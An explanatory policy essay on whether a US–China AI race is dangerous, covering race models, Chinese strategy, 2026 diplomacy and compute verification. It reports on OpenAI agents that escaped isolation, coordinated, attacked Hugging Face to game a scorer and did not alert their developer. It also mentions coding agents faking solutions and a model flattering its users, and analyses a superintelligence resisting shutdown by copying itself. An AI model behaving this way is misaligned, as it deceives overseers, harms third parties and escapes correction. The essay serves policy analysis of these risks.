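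Races were destabilising in these games. Katzke and Futerman report that countries in second place regularly ended up in direct military conflict. The facilitators explain that a country without a treaty protecting its independence may see a rival's radically transformative AI as an existential threat. Players often negotiated international agreements but struggled to make them robust. Cybersecurity was also very important, and unexpected crises could suddenly change the course of AI development.

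These results show how a series of sensible-looking decisions can lead to an attack, but not how often that would happen in reality. The designers built the game around the possibility of transformative AI, which real leaders may not believe in. Players also don't face the real consequences of a nuclear war, and the facilitators reported recurring patterns without comparing racing with a controlled alternative.

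Participants in a RAND exercise on an American and Chinese race to AGI showed more uncertainty than aggression. RAND's *Infinite Potential* reports that they debated how a Chinese company reaching AGI first would harm American security. They wanted the government to be able to assess quickly whether AGI would give its first developer a lasting advantage. Without that ability, a president could face pressure to act without knowing whether it would.

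### Could a faster race be safer?

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, argues in the RAND collection that the greatest danger comes from a long period of ambiguity before AGI arrives. Countries that can't tell how capable a rival's AI is, or how the rival will use it, tend to assume the worst. She compares that period with the years from 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty between the United States and the Soviet Union contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

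Kreps thinks faster development could shorten this period if governments can observe some of each other's progress. Published test results and estimates of computing power would help them form similar expectations. AGI might then reduce the risk of war by simulating how sanctions, a blockade or a military move would look to the other side. Countries could run their own simulations using shared methods, so they wouldn't need to share one AI under international control.

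A modest increase in the annual risk of war could be worth accepting if racing ended the dangerous period sooner. Nobody knows the actual figures, but if the chance of war were 2% a year, it would add up to about 18% over ten years and only 6% over three. Ending the dangerous period in three years instead of ten would then be safer unless racing raised the annual risk above about 6.5%.

The dangerous period might not end when AGI arrives. Countries could go on competing to build superintelligence, and the most capable systems might be secret. Kreps also expected full AGI to take 15 to 30 years when she wrote, which now looks like a long time. If AI is already advancing quickly, racing would shorten the dangerous period by fewer years and leave governments less time to prepare for each new capability.

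Much of Delaney's argument is for transparency, which a race would make harder. A government trying to win has reasons to hide its best models and exaggerate or understate its progress. Delaney also warns that transparency can backfire, since a rival might be calmer not knowing how far behind it is. Test results could reassure a country that its rival had not made a breakthrough, or confirm that it had.

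Miles Brundage, who also contributed to the collection, thinks the pace and complexity of change will themselves make international crises likely. His concern is compatible with Kreps's. A short, open period of development might be safer than a long, secret one, but a short, secret race could combine the dangers they each fear.

### Taiwan and the nuclear button

Taiwan is the most obvious place where competition over AI could become part of a larger war. It makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and China claims it as its territory. Rendall and colleagues argue that an AI race would make a crisis over the island more likely to turn into a war.

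The more the United States values AI, the more it would lose if China blockaded or captured Taiwan. China could also come to see cutting off the island's chips as a way to stop American AI without attacking the United States. Export controls reduce what China itself would lose, because it can legally buy fewer of the best chips made there. But AI alone would be a poor reason to invade, because China still depends on Taiwanese technology for many other products, and a war could destroy the chip factories or cut them off from foreign suppliers.

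Mueller notes that in a war over Taiwan's political status, the United States or China might still attack the other's AI industry to weaken its economy and armed forces, or to force it to make concessions. Data centres in the American interior could become targets even though AI did not cause the war.

Racing could also make a nuclear crisis more dangerous. Rendall and colleagues expect it to speed up military AI and leave people less time to make decisions. A government that feared a disarming strike, especially one weaker than its rival, might then let AI decide whether to launch. The Soviet Perimeter system is a precedent for partly automating retaliation.

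Automation could sometimes help leaders think more clearly, but it could also fail without their noticing. AI might miss something about a crisis that a person would understand intuitively, and an enemy might trick it with misleading data. Officers under pressure could trust its advice too much even if they formally kept the final decision.

In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The commitment is useful but hard to verify, and it doesn't cover the many AI systems that could influence the decision. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that AI won't start a nuclear war soon. A frightened leader acting on bad information is a more immediate danger than a machine launching missiles by itself.

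### A war over a mistaken belief

Preventive war depends on what leaders expect to happen. In the earlier example, the declining country attacked because it expected to keep only 1 unit a year. If the new technology left the balance of power unchanged, the country could have kept about 6 a year. Peace would then have been worth 60 and war still only 45, so attacking would have been a mistake, but the country would have discovered this only afterwards, if at all.

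The same mistake is possible if AI capability levels off. China might attack an American project because it expected superintelligence to disarm its nuclear forces, even though the finished system would have been only slightly better than China's own. Mueller therefore argues that leaders' beliefs about AGI matter more for stability than how fast it is actually approaching. The American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003 shows that a government can fight a preventive war over capabilities its enemy does not have. American officials justified the invasion largely by claiming that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, but inspectors later found no stockpiles.

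Levelling off could also tempt the leading country to settle a dispute or damage a rival's AI before followers catch up. A leader that knew its advantage was small would have little reason to do this, but one that had spent years believing its lead would bring a decisive victory might see the closing gap as its last chance to act.

Advocates of racing can therefore add to the danger even if they are wrong about superintelligence. When American politicians say that the winner will dominate the world, Chinese officials may take it as evidence of what the United States intends. Amodei's hope for an "eternal 1991" may sound threatening to a Communist government that watched the Soviet Union collapse that year.

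In *Import AI 430*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2025) asks whether it is wise to convince policymakers that AI will transform the world if that belief makes an attack more likely. Keeping them ignorant would be a poor solution, since they might panic when the technology surprised them. They need to hear how quickly AI is improving, but also how uncertain a decisive advantage is and how many obstacles a country with a better model would still face in disarming a rival.

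Speeches alone would not reassure China. Mueller warns that foreign governments usually give more weight to actions, and that reputations change slowly. The United States could offer China benefits from AI on the condition that both sides kept behaving well, or help develop AI that would refuse to disempower other countries. China would still need a way to verify these promises, particularly if it believed that a few months could decide its future.

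## Does racing make developers take more risks?

A developer that fears losing by a few months has a reason to skip any safety test that would take that long. Simple models of technology races support this reasoning and suggest that a developer with a wide lead can be more cautious. But American companies have stayed ahead of China while giving outside testers less time. In July 2026, OpenAI failed to notice that hundreds of its own AI agents were attacking another company.

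### Why a close race is dangerous

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which chance sets anywhere between 0 and a maximum, µ. The team then chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow it down, so its score is:

Score = c − s

The team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e measures hostility between the teams. If e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

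Suppose the leader's capability is 0.8 and the follower's is 0.5, both teams know this, and e is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, its score is 0.2. The follower can match that score only by cutting its safety to 0.3, which makes winning worth 0.3 to it. Letting the leader win is also worth 0.3, because the leader's AI has a 60% chance of working and the follower values that success half as much as its own. The follower therefore gains nothing by cutting its safety further to get ahead. If the leader were any more careful, the follower would gain by overtaking it, so the leader stops at 0.6 and the chance of disaster is 40%.

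The same reasoning gives a general rule, up to a maximum of 1:

Leader's safety = capability gap / e

If the gap were 0.5 instead of 0.3, the leader could be completely safe. If it were 0.1, the leader's safety would fall to 0.2 and the chance of disaster would rise to 80%.

Hostility in this model can come from dislike, but Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) point out in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* that it is also high when losing would badly damage a country's security. They expect little corner-cutting over a new fighter jet, even between bitter rivals, because coming second is only slightly worse than coming first. Believing that superintelligence will be decisive therefore makes a race more dangerous, even if the belief is wrong. In the example, raising hostility (e) from 0.5 to 1 raises the chance of disaster from 40% to 70%.

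The next table averages over all the teams' possible capabilities, with µ set to 1. It also covers races in which teams know only their own capability, and races in which they know no team's capability.

| Teams | Hostility (e) | Disaster if teams know nobody's capability | Disaster if each knows only its own | Disaster if all know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
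| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More teams and more hostility both increase the danger here. Armstrong and his co-authors suggest building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects. But a new Manhattan Project that merged the American companies into one could leave fewer teams that were more hostile to each other. When everyone's capability is known, five teams with a hostility of 0.5 are about as dangerous as two teams with a hostility of 1.

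These percentages depend on simplified assumptions and are not forecasts. The model assumes that an AI built without precautions always causes a disaster, and that every unit of safety slows development by the same amount. In practice, some precautions bring in enough revenue to cover their cost, because customers want AI that follows instructions. The model is more useful for showing whether each factor raises or lowers the risk.

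### Should rivals know how close they are?

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the race is safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Suppose two such teams compete, with enmity (e) and the relative importance of capability (µ) both set to 1. If one team lowers its safety level, s, by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by one percentage point, and each extra win is worth s. But the team would have won half the time anyway, and those wins are now slightly less safe. The gain and the loss balance when s is 0.5.

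In the model, e = 1 means that a team considers a rival's win as bad as a disaster. If two such teams each know only their own capability, each sets its safety level at half that capability, so a weak team takes large risks to stay in the race. If both teams' capabilities are public, the danger comes from close races, in which either team could lose by slowing down. As capability becomes more important relative to cutting corners (a higher µ), weak winners become rarer faster than close races do. With µ at 2 and e at 1, the chance of disaster is zero if teams know nothing about capabilities, including their own, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if everything is public.

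Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck, because a weaker research team sometimes makes the discovery first. In their model of two states, a state's performance k is its capability minus its safety, and its chance of winning is:

P(state 1 wins) = e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂))

In this formula, e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, and m is the "decisiveness" of the race, meaning how reliably better performance wins it. Decisiveness in this sense is unrelated to whether the winner gains a decisive strategic advantage. If one state's performance is 0.3 higher than the other's, it wins 57% of the time when m is 1 and 95% of the time when m is 10. When m is infinite, the better performer always wins, as in the older model.

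The two models differ on whether openness makes a race more dangerous. Armstrong and his co-authors generally find that knowing about rivals increases the danger, with exceptions when hostility is low. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public information is safer than private information unless the race is highly decisive. In their main example, with hostility at 0.9, openness is more dangerous only when decisiveness (m) is above about 6. At that point, a state with a performance advantage of 0.3 wins 86% of the time. When luck matters more, cutting corners is less likely to change the result, so states that can see how close the race is have less reason to do it.

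The missile race of the 1950s illustrates the danger of secrecy. Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States responded with a rapid build-up, and by 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's four. Openness could also start a race, as when Sputnik's launch in 1957 showed Americans that they were slightly behind in space. These cases fit the theory, but they are better evidence of how hard states competed than of how safely they worked.

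The right policy on openness for AI depends on how much luck affects who wins the race. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a race to be decisive, with little left to luck, when the new technology extends an existing one. Large AI models fit that description, since they have improved fairly predictably with more compute. If superintelligence needs an idea that nobody has had yet, luck will matter more and openness should be safer.

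Decisiveness can also increase during a race. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the American government could forecast roughly when it would have a bomb, and it spent much more money to get one sooner. If AI follows the same pattern, the pressure to cut corners will be greatest when superintelligence looks close.

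### Is a lead a safety margin?

Anthropic argues in its *2028* paper that if Chinese labs are level with American ones or close behind, companies in both countries will feel pressure to release models without prudent testing. Governments may also hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. Anthropic says a lead of 12 to 24 months would give democracies "critical breathing room" to set rules for the most advanced AI.

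The first model supports this argument, since the leader is more careful when its lead is larger. It also predicts that a follower will be less careful than the leader, and there is some evidence of that. Anthropic reports that only three of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results by 2025. CAISI found that one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests that used a common technique for bypassing safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. But different laws, priorities or budgets could also explain these results.

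The argument works only if the leader uses its lead to be more cautious, which shrinks the lead. A developer that was 12 months ahead and added three months of safety work to each new model would have no lead left after four models, unless its rival also slowed down. Yet in Anthropic's optimistic scenario, the American lead is still growing in 2028. The paper discusses using the time to set rules, but doesn't say that companies would slow down. A government that wants a lead for military or commercial reasons will be reluctant to give it up for more testing.

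Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think racing makes safety research less effective. They use a simple picture from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which a developer is safe as long as its AI is no more capable than the developer knows how to handle. Much safety research, such as testing for deception or dangerous skills, can only warn a developer that it is approaching that limit. The warning is of little use if competition keeps the developer from stopping. Racing also leaves less time for research on each generation of AI. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long before a more capable generation replaces the current one.

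Advocates of speed can reply that safety researchers need advanced AI to study and can use it for some of their work. This argument was stronger a few years ago. Amodei thinks slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense because studying the models of that time was like trying to learn human psychology from bacteria. He thinks an extra year or two now would greatly reduce the risk because current models behave in ways worth studying.

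AI could also help safety research keep up, but only if companies use enough of it for that work. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect competitors to put most of their AI labour into making AI more capable. They cite reports that OpenAI broke its promise to give a fifth of its computing power to a team working on the control of superintelligence. Some precautions also depend on people doing things that AI can't speed up much, such as debating laws and adapting institutions.

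Trying to build a lead could also make a rival hurry. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a country that races may convince its opponent that racing is necessary. In the first model, this would mean greater hostility. If the United States widened its lead from 0.3 to 0.4 but raised hostility from 0.5 to 0.8, the leader's safety would fall from 0.6 to 0.5. Chip controls that slow the rival don't require the leader to skip any tests, so they should be safer than a crash programme unless they provoke much more hostility.

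A desperate follower may be dangerous even if the leader is careful. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, found that a wider gap between rivals reduces risk if they are moderately hostile but increases it if they are very hostile. A follower that can't bear to lose may use a technology before it is safe because it has no other way to catch up. The first model leaves out this danger because it includes only the winner's precautions. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's precautions matter too, both sides take less care, because each receives only part of the benefit of its own caution.

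### Tests, an attack and two pauses

Companies were already cutting corners by 2025, according to Miles Brundage's chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues. Two years earlier, a company might have held back a finished model for many months, but by 2025 companies typically gave outside testers a few days or weeks. Brundage argues that better testing methods explain only some of the change, because if they explained all of it, companies would also be fixing more problems before release. Instead, OpenAI had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users, and several companies' coding agents sometimes faked solutions.

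Brundage also notes that the safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each included a clause under which the company might relax its safeguards if others did. Companies have a sensible reason for such a clause, because a careful company that falls far behind may have little influence over a reckless leader. But if every company has the same clause, a lapse at one can lead the others to relax their safeguards too.

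The most serious known failure came in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from each other, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them discovered a way to exchange messages and roughly 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Many had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it.

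The agents often recognised that they were breaking the rules. One reasoned that the attack was outside its assignment, but added, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), only a handful considered alerting OpenAI, and none did. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI didn't know its agents were attacking Hugging Face.

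METR studied what the agents did, not whether competition had led OpenAI to take too many risks. A developer with no rivals could have made the same mistakes. But the best Chinese models were then about four to eight months behind, and that lead did not ensure that OpenAI watched its agents closely enough. Amodei says that similar but less severe incidents have happened at other companies, including his own.

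OpenAI then did slow down. Axios reported in August that the company would pause some of its reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a second pause, from 20 September to 1 October, when the company stopped training and evaluating all its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI now trains these models without live internet access and has a central system that can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order.

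These pauses are evidence that developers can be cautious despite competition. OpenAI had strong American rivals and still stopped its most important work. But each pause followed a failure, and both were short. Eleven days is about 5% of a seven-month lead, so an American company could be much more cautious without letting China catch up, as long as its American rivals did the same.

### Rival companies and rival countries

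Most arguments that a lead provides a safety margin are about China, but a company also worries about losing customers, investors and staff to a competitor in the same city. Amodei blames commercial incentives for a possible "race to the bottom", and Brundage attributes the corner-cutting he describes to fierce competition between companies. A wider lead over China does not reduce that pressure.

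The first model can show how the two rivalries interact if hostility differs between pairs of teams. Suppose the leading American company is 0.05 ahead of another American company, with a hostility of 0.1, and 0.3 ahead of a Chinese one, with a hostility of 1. With only the American rival, the leader would choose a safety level of 0.5, but the Chinese rival lowers that to 0.3. If chip controls doubled the lead over the Chinese company to 0.6, the leader's safety level would rise only to 0.5. Competition with the American rival would then be the limit, so a wider lead over the Chinese company would not raise safety further.

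Governments can make rival companies in their own country follow the same safety rules, which restrains the least careful company and also lets the leader be more careful without losing the race. In the original two-team example, the leader chose a safety level of 0.6. If a law required at least 0.6 from both teams, the follower could no longer overtake by cutting corners. The leader could then raise its own safety to 0.9 and still win, which would reduce the chance of disaster from 40% to 10%.

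National rivalry makes governments less willing to regulate AI. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* quotes David Sacks warning in early 2025 that China would win "if we hobble ourselves with unnecessary regulations". Anthropic expects governments to regulate less when a race is close, but American officials were already resisting rules when the United States was months ahead.

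Sacks's argument has some logic. A strict rule that binds only American companies could let a less careful Chinese company overtake them. How much time American companies can spend on precautions depends on the size of their lead, but many useful precautions, such as watching what agents do during a test, take far less than several months. Some of the best, such as protecting models from theft, also help to preserve the lead.

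The administration has since accepted some common safeguards. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

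The accord shows that a government determined to beat China can still ask its own companies to be more careful. Because so many of the main competitors signed, each has less reason to fear that safety work will lose it customers. But the commitments are voluntary, so a company under enough pressure could abandon them, and it isn't yet clear how strict the auditors will be. The accord also came less than three months after the attack on Hugging Face, a visible accident that may have done more to bring it about than the size of the American lead.

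### How bad could an accident be?

The attack on Hugging Face hurt nobody and did little economic damage. Amodei warns that agents with the same faults and greater abilities could cause a catastrophe. He worries that within six to 12 months a group of such agents could take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The timing is a guess, but the concern doesn't depend on it. A developer that can't correct its agents' behaviour is relying on their limited abilities to keep people safe, while working to make them more capable.

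People can learn from accidents with weaker AI. Suppose each new generation of AI has a 5% chance of escaping its developer's control. Over five generations, the chance of at least one escape is about 23%. If people can shut the escaped system down, they can study what went wrong and make the next generation safer, as OpenAI did after its incidents. If they can't, they may not get a chance to correct the mistake.

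A superintelligence might be very hard to shut down. Rendall and colleagues explain that almost any goal would give it a reason to stay switched on, because it could achieve little once it was off. It might copy itself across the internet, persuade people to leave it running or break into critical systems to gain bargaining power. They compare a human trying to control it to a small child trying to control an adult. Whether its goals would conflict with human ones is uncertain, but careless development makes a conflict more likely and harder to detect.

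This matters most to people who favour racing because they expect a decisive advantage. If the AI they hope for escaped control, it could defeat the American armed forces as well as the Chinese, so they must also take the worst possible accident into account. An intelligence explosion is the most plausible way to gain a large lead quickly, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that developing AI that fast would also make losing control more likely.

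An AI that escaped control could be dangerous even if superintelligence isn't decisive, because nuclear deterrence might not work on it. It would have no cities to threaten, and destroying its data centres might not destroy every copy. A system could therefore be too weak to give its owner power over a nuclear-armed rival but still able to cause a catastrophe on its own, for example by designing a dangerous pathogen.

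If AI levels off near the ability of human experts, people would have a better chance of noticing that a system had escaped, cutting off the computers it was using and repairing the damage. Other AI systems of similar ability could help. Racing would still cause more accidents, but most would probably resemble large cyberattacks or industrial disasters, which societies can survive.

Developers may not know which of these situations they are in. Rendall and colleagues warn that apparent success in controlling AGI could make companies and governments complacent. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that even if the first AGI is safe, a more powerful successor might not be. A company that has released several powerful models without a disaster will find it easier to justify shorter tests for the next one, particularly if a competitor is about to release its own.

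## Is China racing, and will it accept limits?

China's government wants powerful AI, but the public evidence suggests that it cares more about putting AI to use everywhere than about rushing to superintelligence. It has agreed to discuss AI risks with the United States, but neither country has agreed to slow down.

### What Beijing asks for

Advocates of racing assume that a rival will build superintelligence first unless the United States hurries. A Chinese company might build it first for commercial reasons, without state pressure. But Beijing influences how much money, electricity and chip production the largest Chinese projects get, and only Beijing could agree to limits on those projects.

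In August 2025 China's cabinet, the State Council, set targets under its AI Plus programme for AI agents and AI-equipped devices to reach an adoption rate above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030, in areas such as science, industry, public services and government. China could meet these targets with models no better than today's best. Xi Jinping had also told the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, in April 2025 that AI development should be oriented towards applications.

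In his chapter *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risks at Cambridge, disputes that China is racing to superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues agree that China "does not yet appear bent on racing". The Brookings podcast episode *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026) also treats the two countries as following different strategies. In *America and China are stuck in different AI races*, Rapley (2026) compares the American effort to a series of sprints and the Chinese one to a marathon. He points out that Beijing has pressed employers to slow job losses and built a formal system for regulating AI at home. These policies suggest that Beijing does not put speed above everything else.

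Spending also suggests that China isn't racing, though less clearly. In 2025 Alibaba promised 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, for AI and cloud infrastructure over three years. Microsoft planned to spend about $80 billion on AI data centres in a single year. But export controls limit how many advanced chips Chinese companies can buy, so their lower spending may reflect the controls as much as a lack of ambition.

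China's apparent lack of interest in the American chips it is allowed to buy is more revealing. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that Chinese companies had ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the best chips they could buy under American licences, because China was building its own chip industry. He thinks that industry is probably many years behind, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Turning down H200s makes more sense for a government that cares most about being self-sufficient in ten years than for one that expects the next year or two to decide its future. But Bessent has a reason to play down demand for chips that his government has been criticised for selling, and until recently Chinese companies could rent better ones abroad.

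### Signs of a larger ambition

Other official texts are more ambitious. In a 2017 plan, the State Council set the goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. In April 2023 the Politburo called for attention to developing AGI and to its risks. A month later, the city of Beijing published measures to promote AGI.

Some Chinese companies state their aims as boldly as American ones. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, describes AGI as the company's goal and has said that its problem is the ban on advanced chips, not money. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, went further in September 2025, calling AGI only a beginning and superintelligence the ultimate aim. Such statements help attract staff and investors, but both companies' models are good enough for outsiders to take these aims seriously.

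China's armed forces have an official policy of "intelligentization", which means building AI into weapons, intelligence and command. Anthropic cites the Chinese military's purchases of commercial AI as a reason to keep a lead, but an army can want drones that coordinate their own attacks without expecting superintelligence to make it invincible.

The state also funds chipmaking, and in 2024 it set up the third round of its national semiconductor fund with 344 billion yuan, about $47 billion. Chips made with this money could train enormous models, but they could also go into cars, phones and the AI services that the AI Plus programme promotes. In arguing for export controls, Anthropic assumes that a shortage of chips holds Chinese laboratories back more than a lack of ambition does. Even if that is true of the companies, it doesn't show what the government would do with more chips.

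### A slow start or a different goal?

A government that joined the AI race late can look for years like one mainly interested in adopting AI, since both have smaller projects than the leader and both talk about applications. If they got more chips, the late starter would put most of the new ones into one or two huge training projects, while the other would spread them among cloud companies, factories and public services.

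Secrecy would be another clue that China is racing. Most leading Chinese laboratories still publish details of their models, which helps rivals. If Beijing ordered them to stop, merged their research teams, restricted their staff's travel and put the work under military security, it would probably be preparing a crash programme. But any one of these steps alone could have an innocent explanation. For example, a company may stop publishing to protect its profits, as several American companies have.

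The new American restrictions on overseas data centres test how much speed matters to Chinese developers and to Beijing. If developers now order large numbers of H200s and Beijing lets them, speed matters more to both than Bessent suggests. If Beijing keeps steering them towards slower Chinese chips, it is accepting a delay to become independent.

American behaviour could change whether China races. Kai-Fu Lee, an investor and former head of Google China, called the victories of AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, China's "Sputnik moment", and the 2017 plan followed soon after. Chinese officials had their own reasons to promote AI, but a public demonstration by a foreign company made it urgent. An American crash programme would be a much stronger signal. Advisers in Beijing who wanted a similar Chinese programme could cite the American one, and those who preferred spending the money on hospitals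 and factories would find it harder to argue that superintelligence was a Silicon Valley fantasy.

China might also prefer mutual restraint but race if it expected the United States to race, which is the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman describe. In that case, evidence that China isn't racing today would not show that it would stay out of a race Washington had openly joined.

### What the two governments agreed in 2026

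The diplomacy began inside trade talks. Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng met on 20 September and agreed to set up a formal dialogue on AI, with an emergency line for safety incidents. Bessent hoped for a common understanding on the risks of AI agents escaping control and of attacks by non-state groups, according to Hong Kong Economic Journal's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry counts that round of trade talks as the first AI dialogue.

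Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. He urged safeguards for AI while President Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, and a channel for "SI incidents", using "super intelligence" to mean all AI. It said both sides had agreed to use the term, but China's statement called them an AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House promised the next exchange "by" November, while China promised it "in" November.

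Neither government has explained how serious an incident must be before it warns the other, a gap Berkowitz noted at the time in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026) adds that officials have not said who will staff the channel or what happens after an alert. It is hard to tell whether the attack on Hugging Face would have qualified, and since OpenAI missed that attack, the American government would have had no warning to pass on. The other side also has to answer the call. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

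American officials made clear that they did not want the dialogue to restrict them. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said it must not "drift toward global governance" (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). China's foreign ministry, by contrast, said it was willing to keep talking to the United States but wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026).

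Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow development. Two days later, the China Daily editorial *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026) welcomed talks but accused Washington of contradicting itself by promoting cooperation while restricting technology exports. Washington tightened its chip rules again on 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

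Accounts of that meeting differ. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the two leaders agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. Trump said they had discussed superintelligence with great interest but had not gone into a definition. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not include the phrase "minimum guardrails". It reports that Xi called on both countries to communicate and coordinate on AI's safety risks and to ensure that AI "always remains under human control".

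On 20 November, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. He also said that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", which is a much weaker rule. A swarm of drones that picks its own targets would break the first rule but perhaps not the second. The Chinese account doesn't mention a military agreement, and neither side has explained how it would work (Udinmwen 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). The agreement would extend the 2024 statement by Biden and Xi, which covered only nuclear weapons.

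| Measure | Who has announced it | What remains unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| Regular dialogue on AI | Both governments | Agenda, and whether it met in November |
| Channel for AI incidents | Both governments | What counts as an incident, who staffs the channel, how to respond |
| Exchange of testing methods | Bessent, as an expectation | Which tests, and whether companies must take part |
| "Minimum guardrails" | Press report of the Shenzhen meeting | What the guardrails are |
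| Humans involved in military decisions | Bessent | Whether it covers all decisions or only major ones, and how to check |

All of these are political statements. Neither government has published a treaty, an inspection system or a penalty for breaking a promise. The November round of the dialogue may have taken place alongside the summit, but neither the Chinese account nor Bessent's remarks afterwards describe a separate session. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

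CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that analysts valued the September summit mainly for creating working groups that could keep disputes from escalating. A working channel could stop either government from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it would not restrain a project to build superintelligence.

Nobody knows whether China would accept limits, because the United States has not publicly offered any that would bind both countries. Rapley expects Beijing to reply that Americans who fear their own AI are free to slow down, and he doesn't think China would slow down to help. But a shared limit on training would hold back the leader more than the follower, because it would stop the United States from using its extra chips to pull ahead. China might therefore find it more attractive than a one-sided request. China would probably object to a limit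 that left American export controls in place, much as the Soviet Union objected to the Baruch Plan.

### What inspectors would have to check

An agreement not to build superintelligence needs a rule that inspectors can check, and nobody can directly measure how close a project is to building it. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles. Most proposals therefore limit the computing power used in training, because computing power depends on physical equipment.

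| What to check | How inspectors could do it | How a cheat could avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Track them from the factory, register each one and visit to count them | Smuggle chips, build a secret factory or report false losses |
| Data centres | Use satellite images, building records and visits | Spread chips among ordinary buildings or put them underground |
| Power use | Compare electricity supply and waste heat with declared activity | Generate power on site or hide among other heavy users |
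| Training runs | Examine records from the chips and repeat small parts of the training | Disguise training as everyday use, or falsify the records |

Chips are the best place to start, since very few companies can make the most advanced ones or the machines that produce them. Once inspectors have a complete register of chips, they don't need to examine every one. If a country secretly uses 1% of its registered chips for a banned project, inspectors who check 300 at random have a 95% chance of finding at least one chip used for that project, provided they can recognise banned work.

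The computer scientist Yonadav Shavit suggested a way to do that in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model it was training. The developer would keep a full record of the training, and inspectors would rerun short stretches to see whether they produced the same snapshots. This wouldn't require publishing the model. But the chips would need software that their owners couldn't alter, and each government would have to trust equipment that the other might have tampered with.

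Reinforcement learning makes the checks harder. In older training methods, thousands of chips constantly exchange large amounts of data, which looks quite different from answering customers' questions. In reinforcement learning, the model spends much of its time attempting tasks, which looks a lot like ordinary use. Inspectors would therefore have to monitor chips that supposedly only run finished models.

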